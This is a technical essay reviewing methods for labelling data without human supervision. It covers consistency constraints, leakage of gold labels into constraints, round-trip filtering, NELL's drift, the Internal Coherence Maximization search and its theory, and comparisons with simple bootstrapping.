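The repaired labels satisfy the constraint but are half as accurate as the ones they replaced. They may also be more harmful than the number of wrong labels suggests. Training on the original labels would have pushed the model to accept both answers, while training on the repaired ones pushes it to accept the wrong answer and reject the right one. Nothing in the result marks this group as doubtful, because a repaired group looks just like one that never had a conflict.

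In this example, the more confident answer was wrong. If it had been right, repair would have made all three labels correct. In groups like this one, where one of the two conflicting answers is right, repair raises average accuracy as long as the more confident of the two is right more than half the time. At 70%, the repaired labels are 80% accurate on average, against 67% for the originals. Shrivastava and colleagues report that enforcing consistency improved the accuracy of a model's predictions. Part of any such gain may come from groups where both conflicting answers are wrong. In those groups, changing either True to False raises accuracy, even though the only remaining True is still on a wrong answer.

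Discarding the whole group can't introduce an error, but it reduces coverage and, like a strict confidence threshold, tends to remove the harder questions. A developer can also repair a group only when the leading answer has much higher confidence than the others, and discard it otherwise. A conflict between confidences of 0.95 and 0.55 is a better candidate for repair than one between 0.9 and 0.7. As with a confidence threshold, the developer should choose the cut-off on a gold sample. In the original, small-scale version of ICM, the repair step considers more than confidence. For each conflicting pair, the algorithm tries every allowed combination and keeps the one that best fits all the other labels.

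### Constraints that leak the answers

A constraint can also be too good if it relies on the gold labels. In the TruthfulQA task, the model marks each of several responses to a question True or False. Wen and colleagues give the constraint as "two different answers cannot both be true". Shrivastava and colleagues describe a different constraint, under which a labelling is consistent only if any two responses have the same predicted label exactly when they have the same gold label.

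Writing this rule requires the gold labels, and the rule reveals nearly all of them. Six responses to a question have 64 possible labellings, and the rule allows only two, the gold labelling and its opposite. The model then needs to judge only one response per question correctly. If its most confident verdict is right for 90% of the questions, repair makes the verdicts 90% accurate overall, even if the model was guessing on the other responses.

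Shrivastava and colleagues give the example of a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host a national government, with a set of contradictory responses that all have the same gold label. The constraint requires the model to mark all of them True or all of them False, so if it recognises even one as wrong, it must mark the rest False too. Because the responses contradict one another, a prompt that labels them all True is inconsistent, and the model scores that labelling lower than the all-False one. In such a case the model may also get the last missing bit.

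Nobody has measured how much this helped. Shrivastava and colleagues say only that some of the TruthfulQA performance of ICM and of their own consistency methods might be due to leakage. Leakage probably doesn't explain most of that performance, since Wen and colleagues found that removing the constraint made their TruthfulQA results only moderately worse. Still, a high TruthfulQA score from a method using this constraint is not clean evidence of unsupervised elicitation.

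Requiring that each constraint be computable from the inputs alone keeps gold labels from leaking into it. For maths problems, a program can compare the final numbers in two solutions to the same problem and forbid labelling both True if the numbers differ, without reading the reference answers. Wen and colleagues reran their algorithm on a copy of the data without gold labels to check that they hadn't trained on them by accident. A test like that misses leakage if the data still contains identifiers that group responses and were computed earlier from the gold labels. A more direct test is to shuffle the gold labels and rebuild the constraints. If any constraint changes, it depended on the labels.

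Leakage can also be subtler. The GSM8K test set in these experiments has two candidate solutions per question, always one right and one wrong. The constraint "exactly one is True" would therefore hold for every question, but only because whoever assembled the set knew the answers. A developer with freshly sampled solutions could justify only "at most one is True". Shrivastava and colleagues enforced consistency on training labels but not when measuring a method's final accuracy, because a model in use may have only one candidate answer and nothing to compare it with.

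### Round trips from question to answer and back

The constraints so far apply to verdicts and preferences. When the label is a piece of writing, such as an answer to an open question, two labels rarely contradict each other outright. A developer can instead test whether the question can be recovered from the answer. Machine translation has long used this idea by translating a sentence into another language and back, then comparing the result with the original.

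Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*, applied it to instruction tuning, the training that teaches a base model to answer requests. They started from raw text and treated every paragraph with a question mark as a question and every other paragraph as an answer. They then trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one to write answers to questions and the other to write questions that fit answers. Each model learned to recover the original text from what the other had written. The result is a set of question-answer pairs in which one side comes from the original text, after light rewriting by a model, and the other side is generated. The optional filter works on these pairs in four steps:

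1. The opposite model receives the generated side and tries to reconstruct the original. For a generated answer, for instance, the question-writing model produces a question.
2. A language model converts the original and the reconstruction into vectors that represent their meaning, and the distance between the vectors becomes the pair's score.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the originals into 200 groups of similar texts, so that a subject that is hard to reconstruct doesn't lose most of its examples.
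4. Within each group, the filter drops the 5% of pairs with the largest distances.

Shen and colleagues compared training on all the pairs with training on only the filtered ones. The scores below are average accuracies in per cent, over four general tests for the first four text sources and over eight medical and biological subjects for the last. "Supervised" means training on all the original pairs or, for the two sources that had no usable pairs, on pairs that GPT-4o mini completed.

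| Source of text | Unfiltered | Filtered | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 (general instructions) | 53.2 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 51.1 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| OASST-1 (conversations) | 51.7 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| WikiHow (how-to articles) | 50.6 | 51.1 | 51.0 |
| Medical flashcards | 63.0 | 63.6 | 62.6 |

Shen and colleagues write that filtering improved results on every benchmark, but the Dolly average fell slightly. The gains elsewhere are small, and about two-thirds of the largest, on Alpaca-GPT4, comes from a single test of counterfactual reasoning. They do not report the spread across repeated runs and did not compare the filter with dropping a random 5% of pairs, so the results are at best weak support for the filter. The filter removes only 5% of pairs, so it could hardly change much anyway. The method achieves most of its improvement over the untrained model,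 which averages 47.1 on the general tests, without the filter.

However strict its threshold, a round-trip check can only test whether an answer is specific to its question, not whether it is correct. A strict filter would keep "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899" because the question "When was the Eiffel Tower completed?" is easy to recover from it, even though the right year is 1889. It would reject a correct answer such as "Yes" or "42" because the question can't be recovered from the answer.

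A generated question can also seem to improve over training rounds and still not match its answer. One Dolly answer lists seven animals with the number of legs each has, and the original instruction was to classify them as having two or four legs. After the first round of training, the model wrote a question for this answer about extracting nouns and verbs from a sentence. After the second, it wrote one about classifying words such as "dog" and "run" as nouns or verbs. Shen and colleagues present this as a gradual recovery of the task. The second question does involve classification, but a list of animals and their leg counts doesn't answer it.

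### Constraint-driven learning and NELL

Researchers used constraints in self-training well before large language models. Chang, Ratinov and Roth (2007), in *Guiding Semi-Supervision with Constraint-Driven Learning*, trained a simple statistical model to mark the author, title, date and other fields in bibliographic references. They wrote rules such as "each field appears at most once" and "a new field can begin only at a punctuation mark". In each round, the model labelled 1,000 unlabelled references using the rules, and Chang and colleagues retrained it on the result. Starting from 20 gold-labelled references, the model labelled 70.1% of words correctly without self-training, 75.0% with self-training, and 79.6% when the rules guided the self-training. Applying the rules at test time helped even more, raising accuracy from 70.1% to 81.1% for the model without self-training and from 79.6%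 to 86.1% for the one trained with the rules.

Two of their design choices bear on repair. One was to make constraints soft, because correct labellings sometimes break a good rule. They scored each labelling by

model score − Σ (penalty for rule *i* × distance from the nearest labelling that obeys rule *i*)

A labelling's distance from satisfying a rule is roughly the number of labels that would have to change. On apartment advertisements, the model reached 76.3% without constraints and 78.7% when no labelling was allowed to break a rule. It reached 80.6% when each violation instead lowered a labelling's score as much as a tenfold drop in probability would. For a developer filtering model labels, this suggests counting a violation of a rule like transitivity as evidence against a labelling, and rejecting a labelling outright only when it breaks a rule that has no exceptions.

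Another approach is to keep several repairs. Suppose a row of labels must be some 1s followed by some 0s, and the model produces 11101000. Changing one label gives either 11111000 or 11100000. Chang and colleagues argued that training on only one of these can bias the model, so they trained on the 50 best-scoring labellings of each example. Their reasoning is sound, and it applies equally to a group of answers in which two could plausibly be True, but in their experiments the change rarely shifted results by more than a percentage point. McCallum (2012) describes a method that goes further by keeping the labels uncertain throughout training, and it needs less computation than an earlier method that also used constraints.

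The Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL) used constraints on a much larger scale. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues built it to collect facts from the web continuously, starting from 10 to 15 examples for each of 123 categories and 55 relations (*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, 2010). The danger in such a system is drift, a form of confirmation bias in which one wrong fact leads to others. Mitchell (2010), one of NELL's builders, illustrated drift with a program that learns about cities. From "Paris" and "Seattle" it learns the pattern "live in X", which also matches "live in denial". It then adds "denial" to its list of cities, learns the pattern "traits such as X" from it, and adds "anxiety".

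NELL's designers tried to stop this with two constraints. Mutual exclusion stopped the program from adding a name to a category if the name already belonged to an incompatible one. Type checking stopped it from accepting a relation, such as an athlete playing for a team, unless the two names were at least candidates for the right categories. Carlson (2010) argued more generally in his doctoral thesis that this kind of training is more successful when the program learns many linked categories at once.

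The constraints did not stop the drift. NELL ran for 67 days and accepted 242,453 facts, of which an estimated 74% were correct. The share that was correct fell from 90% in the first third of the run to 71% in the second and 57% in the last. Accuracy fell partly because NELL found the easiest facts first, but Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that its mistakes also led to further mistakes. The drift might have been worse without the constraints, but they did not test this.

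An example from NELL shows how an error can get past both rules. NELL correctly listed "cookies" as a baked good, learned from this that baked goods appear in the pattern "X are enabled in", and so found "persistent cookies", a term from web browsing. A second component, which classifies names by their form, approved the phrase because it ends in "cookies". Mutual exclusion could have blocked it only if NELL had already placed the phrase in a category incompatible with baked goods. NELL also never withdrew a fact it had accepted, so once it had put a name in the wrong category, mutual exclusion kept that name out of the right one.

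## Searching for a label set that hangs together

Constraints exclude some labellings but don't determine which of the rest to use, and repairing by confidence handles only one consistency group at a time. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) instead scores the whole label set at once. Unlike NELL, it can also change a label it has already accepted.

### Scoring a set of labels

The main part of ICM's score is mutual predictability, which measures how well the model can predict each label when its prompt contains all the other examples with their labels. Wen and colleagues define it as

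mutual predictability = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other examples with their labels)

where xᵢ is an example and yᵢ is its label. The best possible total is zero, which would mean that the model predicts every label with certainty. A label with a predicted probability of 90% contributes −0.11 and a coin flip contributes −0.69, so 1,000 labels score about −105 in the one case and −693 in the other. The score is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can pick up from the examples in its prompt.

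That pattern need not be the one the developer wants. A set in which every label is True is also easy to predict, so ICM subtracts a count of contradictions:

*U* = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Wen and colleagues subtract the sum of a function over pairs of labels as a measure of inconsistency. The formula makes sense only if the function equals 1 when two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise, but they describe it as checking whether two labels are consistent, which suggests the reverse. The sum covers every pair in both orders, so each contradictory pair counts twice. The constant α, which they start at 50, sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

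Finding the labelling with the highest *U* is infeasible because 2,560 True/False labels allow 2²⁵⁶⁰ labellings, or about 10⁷⁷⁰. The developer can't choose the labels one by one either, because each label is part of the prompt for all the others, and changing it can alter every term in the sum. Scoring a single labelling takes one model call per label, with all the other examples in each prompt.

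### The search loop

ICM therefore uses an approximate search modelled on simulated annealing, a method that sometimes accepts a change for the worse so as not to get stuck, and does so less often as it goes on. The developer first gives random labels to 8 examples and repairs any contradictions among them. The search then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an example at random, labelled or not. An unlabelled example that shares a consistency group with a labelled one gets about 100 times the usual weight.
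2. Put all the other labelled examples in the prompt and give the chosen example its most probable label.
3. Repair contradictions. For each conflicting pair, try every combination of labels that the constraint allows and choose the one with the highest *U*.
4. Compare *U* before and after. If it rose, keep the new label set. Otherwise, keep the new set with probability exp(change in *U* / *T*), or else go back to the old one.

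Starting with 8 random labels is a compromise between starting with none and labelling every example. Without any labelled examples, the model has too little information about the task and does little better than chance. When Wen and colleagues labelled every example at the start, either at random or with the model's unaided predictions, the search often got stuck near that poor starting point. A few bad labels do less harm, because the search can pick those examples again and relabel them.

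The extra weight in step 1 makes the search use the constraints early. Suppose the 8 labelled examples each have three unlabelled relatives in a set of 2,560. The weighting raises the chance of picking one of those 24 relatives from less than 1% to about 49%.

The search repairs contradictions before comparing scores, which makes it less likely to reject a correct new label because of an older mistake. If the set already marks a wrong answer True, marking the right answer True creates a contradiction, and a search that scored the set immediately might reject the new label. Step 3 tries switching the older label to False before scoring. Repair can still resolve the contradiction in favor of the wrong label, as the previous section showed.

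The temperature *T* controls how readily the search accepts a lower score. At step *n* it is

*T* = max(0.01, 10 / (1 + 0.99 ln *n*))

At the first step, *T* is 10, and the search accepts a drop of 5 in *U* with probability exp(−5/10), or 61%. By step 100, *T* has fallen to 1.8, and the probability is about 6%. After that, the temperature falls very slowly and is still 1.1 at step 2,560, so in practice it never reaches the minimum of 0.01.

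With α at 50, a drop of 5 in *U* is a drop of only 0.1 in log probability. Adding a label can lower *U* that much, because mutual predictability is a sum of negative terms. If the model gives a new label a 90% probability and the label doesn't make any others easier to predict, *U* falls by 5.3. At step 100, the search would accept such a label about 5% of the time. With α at 20, *U* would fall by 2.1 and the search would accept the label 31% of the time. This probably explains why Wen and colleagues found that a large α usually gives better labels but can make the search reject new ones too often. When the search was too slow, they lowered α to 20 or 30, which doesn't require gold labels.

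### Four comparisons

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with the claims about honesty and software tests from the previous section:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must get different labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. Wen and colleagues don't give any probabilities, so the ones in this table are invented. For simplicity, every label in a row has the same probability given the other three.

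| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | Mutual predictability | Contradictions counted | *U* at α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −321.9 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 4 | −25.1 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.92 | −0.33 | 4 | −20.7 |

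The first labelling is correct. The second reverses every label, which satisfies the constraint but conflicts with what the model has learned about the word "harmless". The third gets one pair right and the other wrong, and the model can't infer either pair's labels from the other's.

All-True matches the right labelling on predictability in the fourth row, because a model shown three Trues readily predicts another. Its two contradictory pairs each count twice, which lowers *U* by 4. But *U* multiplies predictability by 50, so a gain of only 0.08 in log probability would offset this. In the last row, the model's confidence in the run of Trues is 92% instead of 90%, which is enough to give all-True a higher *U* than the right labelling.

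Adding more examples wouldn't change this, because every mirrored pair adds 2 to the penalty but also adds two labels to the sum, so the penalty stays at 0.02 units of log probability per label. The all-True labelling scores higher whenever it makes each label about 2% more probable than the correct labelling does. This helps explain why Wen and colleagues found that maximising *U* alone still left many contradictions, and why they added the repair step. If the search repairs each mirrored pair as soon as both labels are True, a long run of Trues can't build up.

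The paper's pseudocode makes a repair only if the repair raises *U*, a condition that the description in the body of the paper doesn't include. In a set that is already mostly True, changing one label to False could easily lower predictability by more than the contradiction's weight of 0.04 units, and the contradiction would then stay. Always applying the best allowed combination, even when that lowers *U*, seems closer to the purpose of the step.

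### Larger datasets

The basic algorithm needs every labelled example to fit in the model's prompt. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, therefore lists long inputs as one of its two main limitations. The other is that it can't elicit a concept that isn't salient to the model. The algorithm is also slow, because it handles one example at a time.

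The scalable version replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning:

1. Label every example with the base model and repair each consistency group by its most confident label.
2. Split the examples at random into folds, keeping each consistency group within one fold.
3. For each fold, fine-tune a model on the labels in all the other folds, then use it to relabel the examples in the fold left out.
4. Repair the new labels in the same way as in step 1.
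5. Merge the folds and repeat from step 2 with a new split.

Measuring mutual predictability exactly would take a separate fine-tuned model for every example. With 5,000 examples split into ten folds, the developer trains ten models per round, each on 4,500 labels instead of 4,999. The approximation is good if the missing 499 labels would have changed few predictions.

Keeping groups together also prevents a shortcut. If "A is better than B" were in the training folds and "B is better than A" in the held-out one, the fine-tuned model could get the second label by reversing the first, without judging the replies. The basic algorithm allows this because the prompt for each label includes its mirrored partner, so part of the mutual predictability may come from the model recognising mirrored pairs.

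The scalable version never computes *U* and has no temperature or acceptance step. It sets each label to the most likely one given the labels in other folds, but doesn't test whether the change makes those other labels harder to predict, so a round can lower the overall score. Without the acceptance step, it is close to bootstrapping, in which the developer gives the model its own labels as examples for the next round. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes bootstrapping as about as accurate as ICM while requiring much less compute.

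The scalable version starts by labelling every example with the model's unaided predictions, although Wen and colleagues had found that this often trapped the basic search. They don't explain why the two versions start differently. Perhaps relabelling a whole fold at once makes it easier to escape a bad start.

The pseudocode also fine-tunes the main model on all the labels at the end of each round and carries that model into the next. So from the second round on, the model that relabels a fold has already trained on that fold's old labels, which defeats the purpose of leaving them out. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* describes a closely related procedure that restarts training from the original model each round. It warns that continuing from the previous round's model usually leads to "model collapse", a progressive loss of quality in models trained on their own output.

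### Coherence as a regulariser

Labels can fit together and still be wrong, so it isn't obvious why this search should find correct ones. In the same paper, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues propose an explanation based on a quantity they call coherence:

coherence = log₂ P(y₁ | x₁) + log₂ P(y₂ | x₂, first label) + log₂ P(y₃ | x₃, first two labels) + …

For coherence, the model predicts each label from only the earlier ones, rather than from all the others as in mutual predictability. If the model's predictions obeyed the laws of probability exactly, the order of the examples wouldn't matter, and coherence would be the log probability of the whole label set. Real language models are sensitive to order, so this holds only approximately.

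Coherence is the negative of the number of bits needed to record the labels using a code based on the model's predictions, so maximising it means finding the labels with the shortest description. A thousand labels take 1,000 bits if the model assigns each one a 50% probability given the earlier ones, and about 152 bits if it assigns each one 90%.

The two measures can disagree when labels support each other in a circle. Suppose the model gives a pair of answers a 1% chance of being right together, but gives each answer a probability of 1 once the other is known. Mutual predictability is then zero, the best possible score. Coherence is log₂ 0.01, or −6.6, because it also counts the log probability of the first answer on its own. Qiu and colleagues note that philosophers have raised a similar worry about circularity in reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting principles and particular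 judgements until they agree.

In large label sets this difference mostly disappears, since the model has to discover the pattern only once. Coherence therefore doesn't exclude degenerate labellings. Suppose the model initially gives "everything is True" a 0.1% chance of being the rule and the right concept a 50% chance. It predicts each label with 99% probability under the first rule and 90% under the second, because some examples are hard to judge. After about 65 labels, all-True is the more coherent labelling. These numbers are invented, but in general a simple rule that the model can apply with certainty will eventually score higher than a correct concept that it applies with some doubt, unless a constraint excludes the simple rule.

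Qiu and colleagues interpret coherence as a regulariser, a penalty on complicated solutions that keeps a learner from fitting a small sample too closely. In their setting, the developer has *N* gold labels and many unlabelled examples. Many labellings of the whole set agree with the gold labels, and the developer picks the one that maximises accuracy on the gold labels minus a penalty:

penalty = √((2 × description length in bits + log₂ *e* + log₂(1/δ)) / 2*N*)

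Here δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The description length depends on which model's predictions the code uses, and the main result concerns that choice.

### What the theory proves

Theorem 5.5 gives a lower limit on the accuracy of the chosen labelling. Let *Q* be the true source of the labels, treated as a probability distribution over labellings, and let *P* be the distribution that the model expects. Leaving out a term that vanishes in the limit, the theorem states that with probability 1 − δ,

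accuracy ≥ average accuracy under *Q* − √(2 log₂(1/δ) / *N*) − √(2 / (*N* log₂(1/δ))) × (H(*Q*) + KL(*Q*‖*P*))

H(*Q*) measures how unpredictable the true source is, and KL(*Q*‖*P*) measures how far the model's expectations are from it. Only the KL term depends on the model, so the guarantee is strongest when the model's expectations are as close as possible to the true source. (The published statement gives H(*Q*) the opposite sign, but the identity used in the proof leads to the version here. The slip doesn't affect which model is best.)

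Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation because it has learned from the largest available sample of human text. This assumption is reasonable, but it isn't part of the proof, and it is less plausible for specialised tasks that the training data hardly covers.

The guarantee is weak. It applies only when log₂(1/δ) is much larger than the description length, which means allowing for extraordinarily unlikely bad luck. If "much larger" means ten times larger, then for the 1,000 verdicts that needed 152 bits, the theorem is useful only if the developer has more than 3,040 gold labels, over three times the number of verdicts. With fewer, the second term in the formula exceeds 1.

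Qiu and colleagues point out that maximising a lower limit on accuracy is not the same as maximising accuracy, and that a method with the best worst case can still do worse than other methods on typical problems. They also didn't compare coherence with other regularisers in experiments. The theorem gives a reason to use a model whose expectations are close to the truth, but it doesn't show that the most coherent labels are the most accurate.

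Moreover, ICM has no gold labels at all, so the theorem doesn't cover it. The link between the two is Conjecture 5.9, for which Qiu and colleagues offer only a heuristic argument. It starts from an identity that they do prove, for models whose predictions obey the laws of probability:

log P(new labels | pretraining data) + log P(pretraining data) = log P(new labels) + log P(pretraining data | new labels)

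The second term on the left doesn't depend on the new labels, so choosing the labels that are most coherent according to the pretrained model amounts to choosing labels that are simple on their own and would also help predict the pretraining data. This resembles the regularised objective, with the pretraining data in place of the gold labels.

According to the conjecture, the two objectives become equivalent for large datasets if the developer uses the right number of unlabelled examples, which grows in proportion to the amount of pretraining data relevant to the task. With far more examples, agreement among the new labels could outweigh what the model learned in pretraining. The argument assumes that a model's total prediction loss is roughly proportional to its number of errors, and that averages over examples converge as the dataset grows. Qiu and colleagues prove neither assumption for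 language models. Even a proof of the conjecture would not fully cover ICM, because ICM maximises mutual predictability rather than coherence.

Qiu and colleagues also offer a condition for avoiding a labelling that is coherent but false. The right answers need not be the ones the model rates most likely on each question, but together they must be more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from the model. This condition seems too weak, because the search looks for the most coherent labelling, and a false labelling could be more coherent than the true one even if the true one is above average. They acknowledge that we don't yet know whether the knowledge in a pretrained model is enough to identify the right labelling.

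### Early tests of the theory

The experiments in the same paper are small. In one, Qiu and colleagues had the 1-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 answer 100 GSM8K questions. In each of 40 rounds, they kept a random share of its answers in the prompt as examples and resampled the rest. Accuracy on 200 other questions rose from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, depending on the share kept. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with a different prompt, so the procedure may have brought out ability that a better prompt would also bring out.

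In early runs, the answers sometimes collapsed into a narrow pattern that was coherent but inaccurate. The researchers reduced this by generating about half of the new answers with the original prompt instead of the latest one.

Qiu and colleagues also tested which kind of model best judges coherence. They used Qwen3 models of different sizes to score the coherence of eight models' answers to open-ended research questions, then compared the scores with the eight models' ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote on answers. As the Qwen3 models got larger, the match with the ratings improved most for base models and least for chat models. This fits the theorem, which implies that a model close to the source of the data is a better judge, and it supports ICM's use of base models. But eight models is a small sample, and votes measure popularity as well as truth.

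Resampling a model's answers in light of each other can make them more alike but worse. The clearest example is a test in which Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 scientific questions and 4 emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job, and repeatedly resampled each answer with the others in the prompt. After 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers had taken on the style of the emotional ones. One answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers say they chose the setup in which the effect was clearest, and they measured style rather than accuracy, but the change in style made the photosynthesis answer a worse explanation.

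## What the label search achieves, and what does the work

ICM is best judged by how well a model does on gold-labelled examples after learning from ICM's labels. Wen and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 base models, using the one with 8 billion parameters (8B) for the GSM8K maths verdicts and the one with 70 billion (70B) for TruthfulQA and Alpaca, a set of user queries, each with two replies to compare. The training sets had 2,560 examples each for GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and 2,048 for Alpaca.

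### Accuracy against gold and human labels

The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the spread over repeated runs. The reference labels are gold labels except on Alpaca, where they are human preferences.

| Task | Prompt without examples | ICM labels | Reference labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths verdicts | 48 | 77.0 ± 0.8 | 78.1 ± 0.5 | 75.1 ± 0.7 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 90.9 ± 0.6 | 92.0 ± 1.0 | 81.9 ± 1.6 | 63.0 |
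| Alpaca | 50 | 68.0 ± 0.7 | 65.5 ± 0.6 | 65.2 ± 0.5 | 53.0 |
| Author gender | about 65 | 79.7 ± 0.4 | 80.5 ± 0.3 | 77.0 ± 0.0 | – |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on all three tasks that had them. It scored about 20 points above the human annotators on author gender. On TruthfulQA, ICM fell moderately short of gold labels with the 8B model and roughly matched them with the 70B model.

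ICM's 2.5-point lead on Alpaca is less impressive than it looks. Each human training label came from a single annotator, while each test label was a majority vote of four, so ICM beat noisy human labels. With 933 test pairs, each accuracy also has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points on top of the spread between runs, so chance could explain part of the lead.

For the GPT-4o column, Wen and colleagues sampled ten labels per example from GPT-4o and trained the Llama models on the majority label. ICM did better on every task, even though OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o extensively on human feedback. ICM's largest lead, 9 points on TruthfulQA, may be partly due to the constraint that leaked gold labels.

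### Reward models and assistants

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chat assistant. A reward model scores replies, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write replies that score well. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, they used ICM to label 6,000 preference pairs from the data used to train Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A reward model trained on those pairs labelled the rest of the nearly 400,000 pairs in the set, and they trained the final reward model on the full set. It scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels.

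They then trained two assistants from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model, one with each reward model. The assistant trained without human labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the human-supervised one. The reward model that Anthropic had used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, so the result reflects that model's scores and is only indirect evidence of what users would prefer. The released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer on more data, won 92% of its comparisons with the human-supervised assistant.

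The January 2026 revision uses Claude 4 Sonnet instead, and its results are more mixed. The assistant trained without human labels did better than its human-supervised counterpart on chat and safety but worse on maths and code.

Wen and colleagues trained reward models from Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 4 Sonnet on smaller datasets of either 512 or 5,000 preference pairs. With ICM labels on 5,000 pairs, the average RewardBench score was 0.69 for Haiku and 0.79 for Sonnet. These scores were 15.2% higher for Haiku and 6% higher for Sonnet than with 512 human labels, which is a fair comparison when a developer can't afford more human labels. When both methods had 5,000 pairs, ICM labels gave a slightly higher score for Haiku, but human labels gave a higher score for Sonnet.

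The difference was clearest on difficult chat comparisons and a maths test. Most reward models were close to chance on both, but Sonnet reached 0.66 after training on 5,000 human labels. Wen and colleagues explain that an unsupervised method can't go beyond the abilities a model already has, but this doesn't fully explain why only the stronger model benefited from human labels. Perhaps Haiku was too weak to learn the harder distinctions from 5,000 examples, whatever their source.

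### What the original ablations show

Wen and colleagues tested whether a model does well on ICM's labels simply because it tolerates mistakes in its training data. They created labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, then put each set in the model's prompt. ICM's labels always gave substantially better results. They suspect that ICM's labels, including the wrong ones, are closer to how the model itself understands the task. Random errors would contradict that understanding, making it harder for the model to find a pattern in the examples.

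Another experiment, on TruthfulQA with the 8B model, tested whether the search depends on good initial labels by starting it from gold, random or entirely wrong ones. Random labels gave about the same average accuracy as gold labels, with slightly more variation between runs. Entirely wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately.

Removing the constraints did little harm on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca it almost always led the search to give every example the same label. Wen and colleagues report that the best runs without constraints often did as well as those with them, but more runs collapsed. They conclude that mutual predictability is the most important part of the algorithm.

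None of the ablations removes mutual predictability while keeping everything else, so they can't show how much of the gain would remain without it.

### Random labels, consistency and bootstrapping

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues supplied much of the missing comparison in their January 2026 post. They tested simple methods that never compute mutual predictability, using the same datasets and similar settings, and measured how much of the possible gain each method achieved:

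share of the gap recovered = (method − no examples) / (gold labels − no examples)

If a model scores 50% without examples and 70% with gold labels, a method that reaches 68% has recovered 90% of the gap.

The simplest method was to put a few examples with random labels in the prompt, half True and half False. This recovered between 53% and 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model's accuracy within a percentage point of its accuracy with a gold-label prompt. Four such examples raised accuracy by about 10 points on maths and 13 on TruthfulQA. Random labels carry no information about which answers are right, so these gains must come from showing the model what the task looks like and how to respond. Much of the difference between the first two columns of the table above may therefore have little to do with the quality of ICM's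 labels.

This appears to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that random errors do harm even on Alpaca, but the number of examples may explain the difference. A few randomly labelled examples show the format, but a long list may also teach the model the noise. In the maths task, accuracy with random labels peaked at about 61% with four examples, while accuracy with gold labels kept rising to about 68% with sixteen. Wen and colleagues put as many examples in the prompt as would fit, up to 160 for Alpaca.

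Bootstrapping made up most of the remaining difference. The procedure has three steps:

1. Prompt the model without examples to label a random subset of the training data.
2. Use eight of those labels, four True and four False, as examples in prompts for labelling another subset.
3. Use the new labels as examples in a longer prompt, with 128 of them for answering test questions or 32 for producing training labels.

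The developer can also enforce the constraints after each round of labelling. This method, bootstrapping with constraints, recovered 83–100% of the gap when the labels went into a prompt. When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned the model on labels from this method, the model recovered 91–99%, compared with 62–96% for labels from prompts with random examples. More rounds or longer prompts added at most 1 or 2 points.

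The datasets differed in how much bootstrapping they needed. On TruthfulQA, each round helped, while maths needed at least two rounds to improve much. On Alpaca, there was little left to gain after using random labels. The developer could skip bootstrapping for maths and Alpaca, because fine-tuning on the model's unaided predictions, once they satisfied the constraints, almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels. This did not work on TruthfulQA.

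Shrivastava and colleagues also tried passing on only the most confident of the 512 predictions, 64 True and 64 False. They expected this to imitate ICM's acceptance step, which might favour easy questions early in the search. It helped on TruthfulQA after one round, but over more rounds it was little better than choosing at random.

These results make it doubtful that ICM needs its compute-intensive search, but they don't show that mutual predictability is irrelevant. Bootstrapping labels each example based on other labels, which often makes the labels easier to predict from one another. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* describes simple bootstrapping as approximately sampling label sets in proportion to their joint probability, so more coherent sets turn up more often. ICM instead searches for the label set that maximizes a closely related score. On these datasets, that search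 seems to have improved results very little over bootstrapping.

### How far the comparison goes

A formatting detail makes the direct comparison with ICM less reliable. Wen and colleagues' prompts ended in a space. Llama's tokeniser usually attaches a space to the start of the next word, so a separate space at the end of a prompt is unusual and tends to precede a number. Given "The capital of France is" followed by a space, the model continued with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved accuracy slightly for prompts without examples and more for prompts with random labels.

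Shrivastava and colleagues removed the space for their own methods but had to use Wen and colleagues' published figures for ICM, which might have been higher without the space. This doesn't affect the shares of the gap, because both ends of the gap come from their own runs. The space also weakens Wen and colleagues' argument that Llama had not memorised the datasets. They cite the near-chance accuracy of unaided prompts as evidence, but an awkward prompt would also lower that accuracy.

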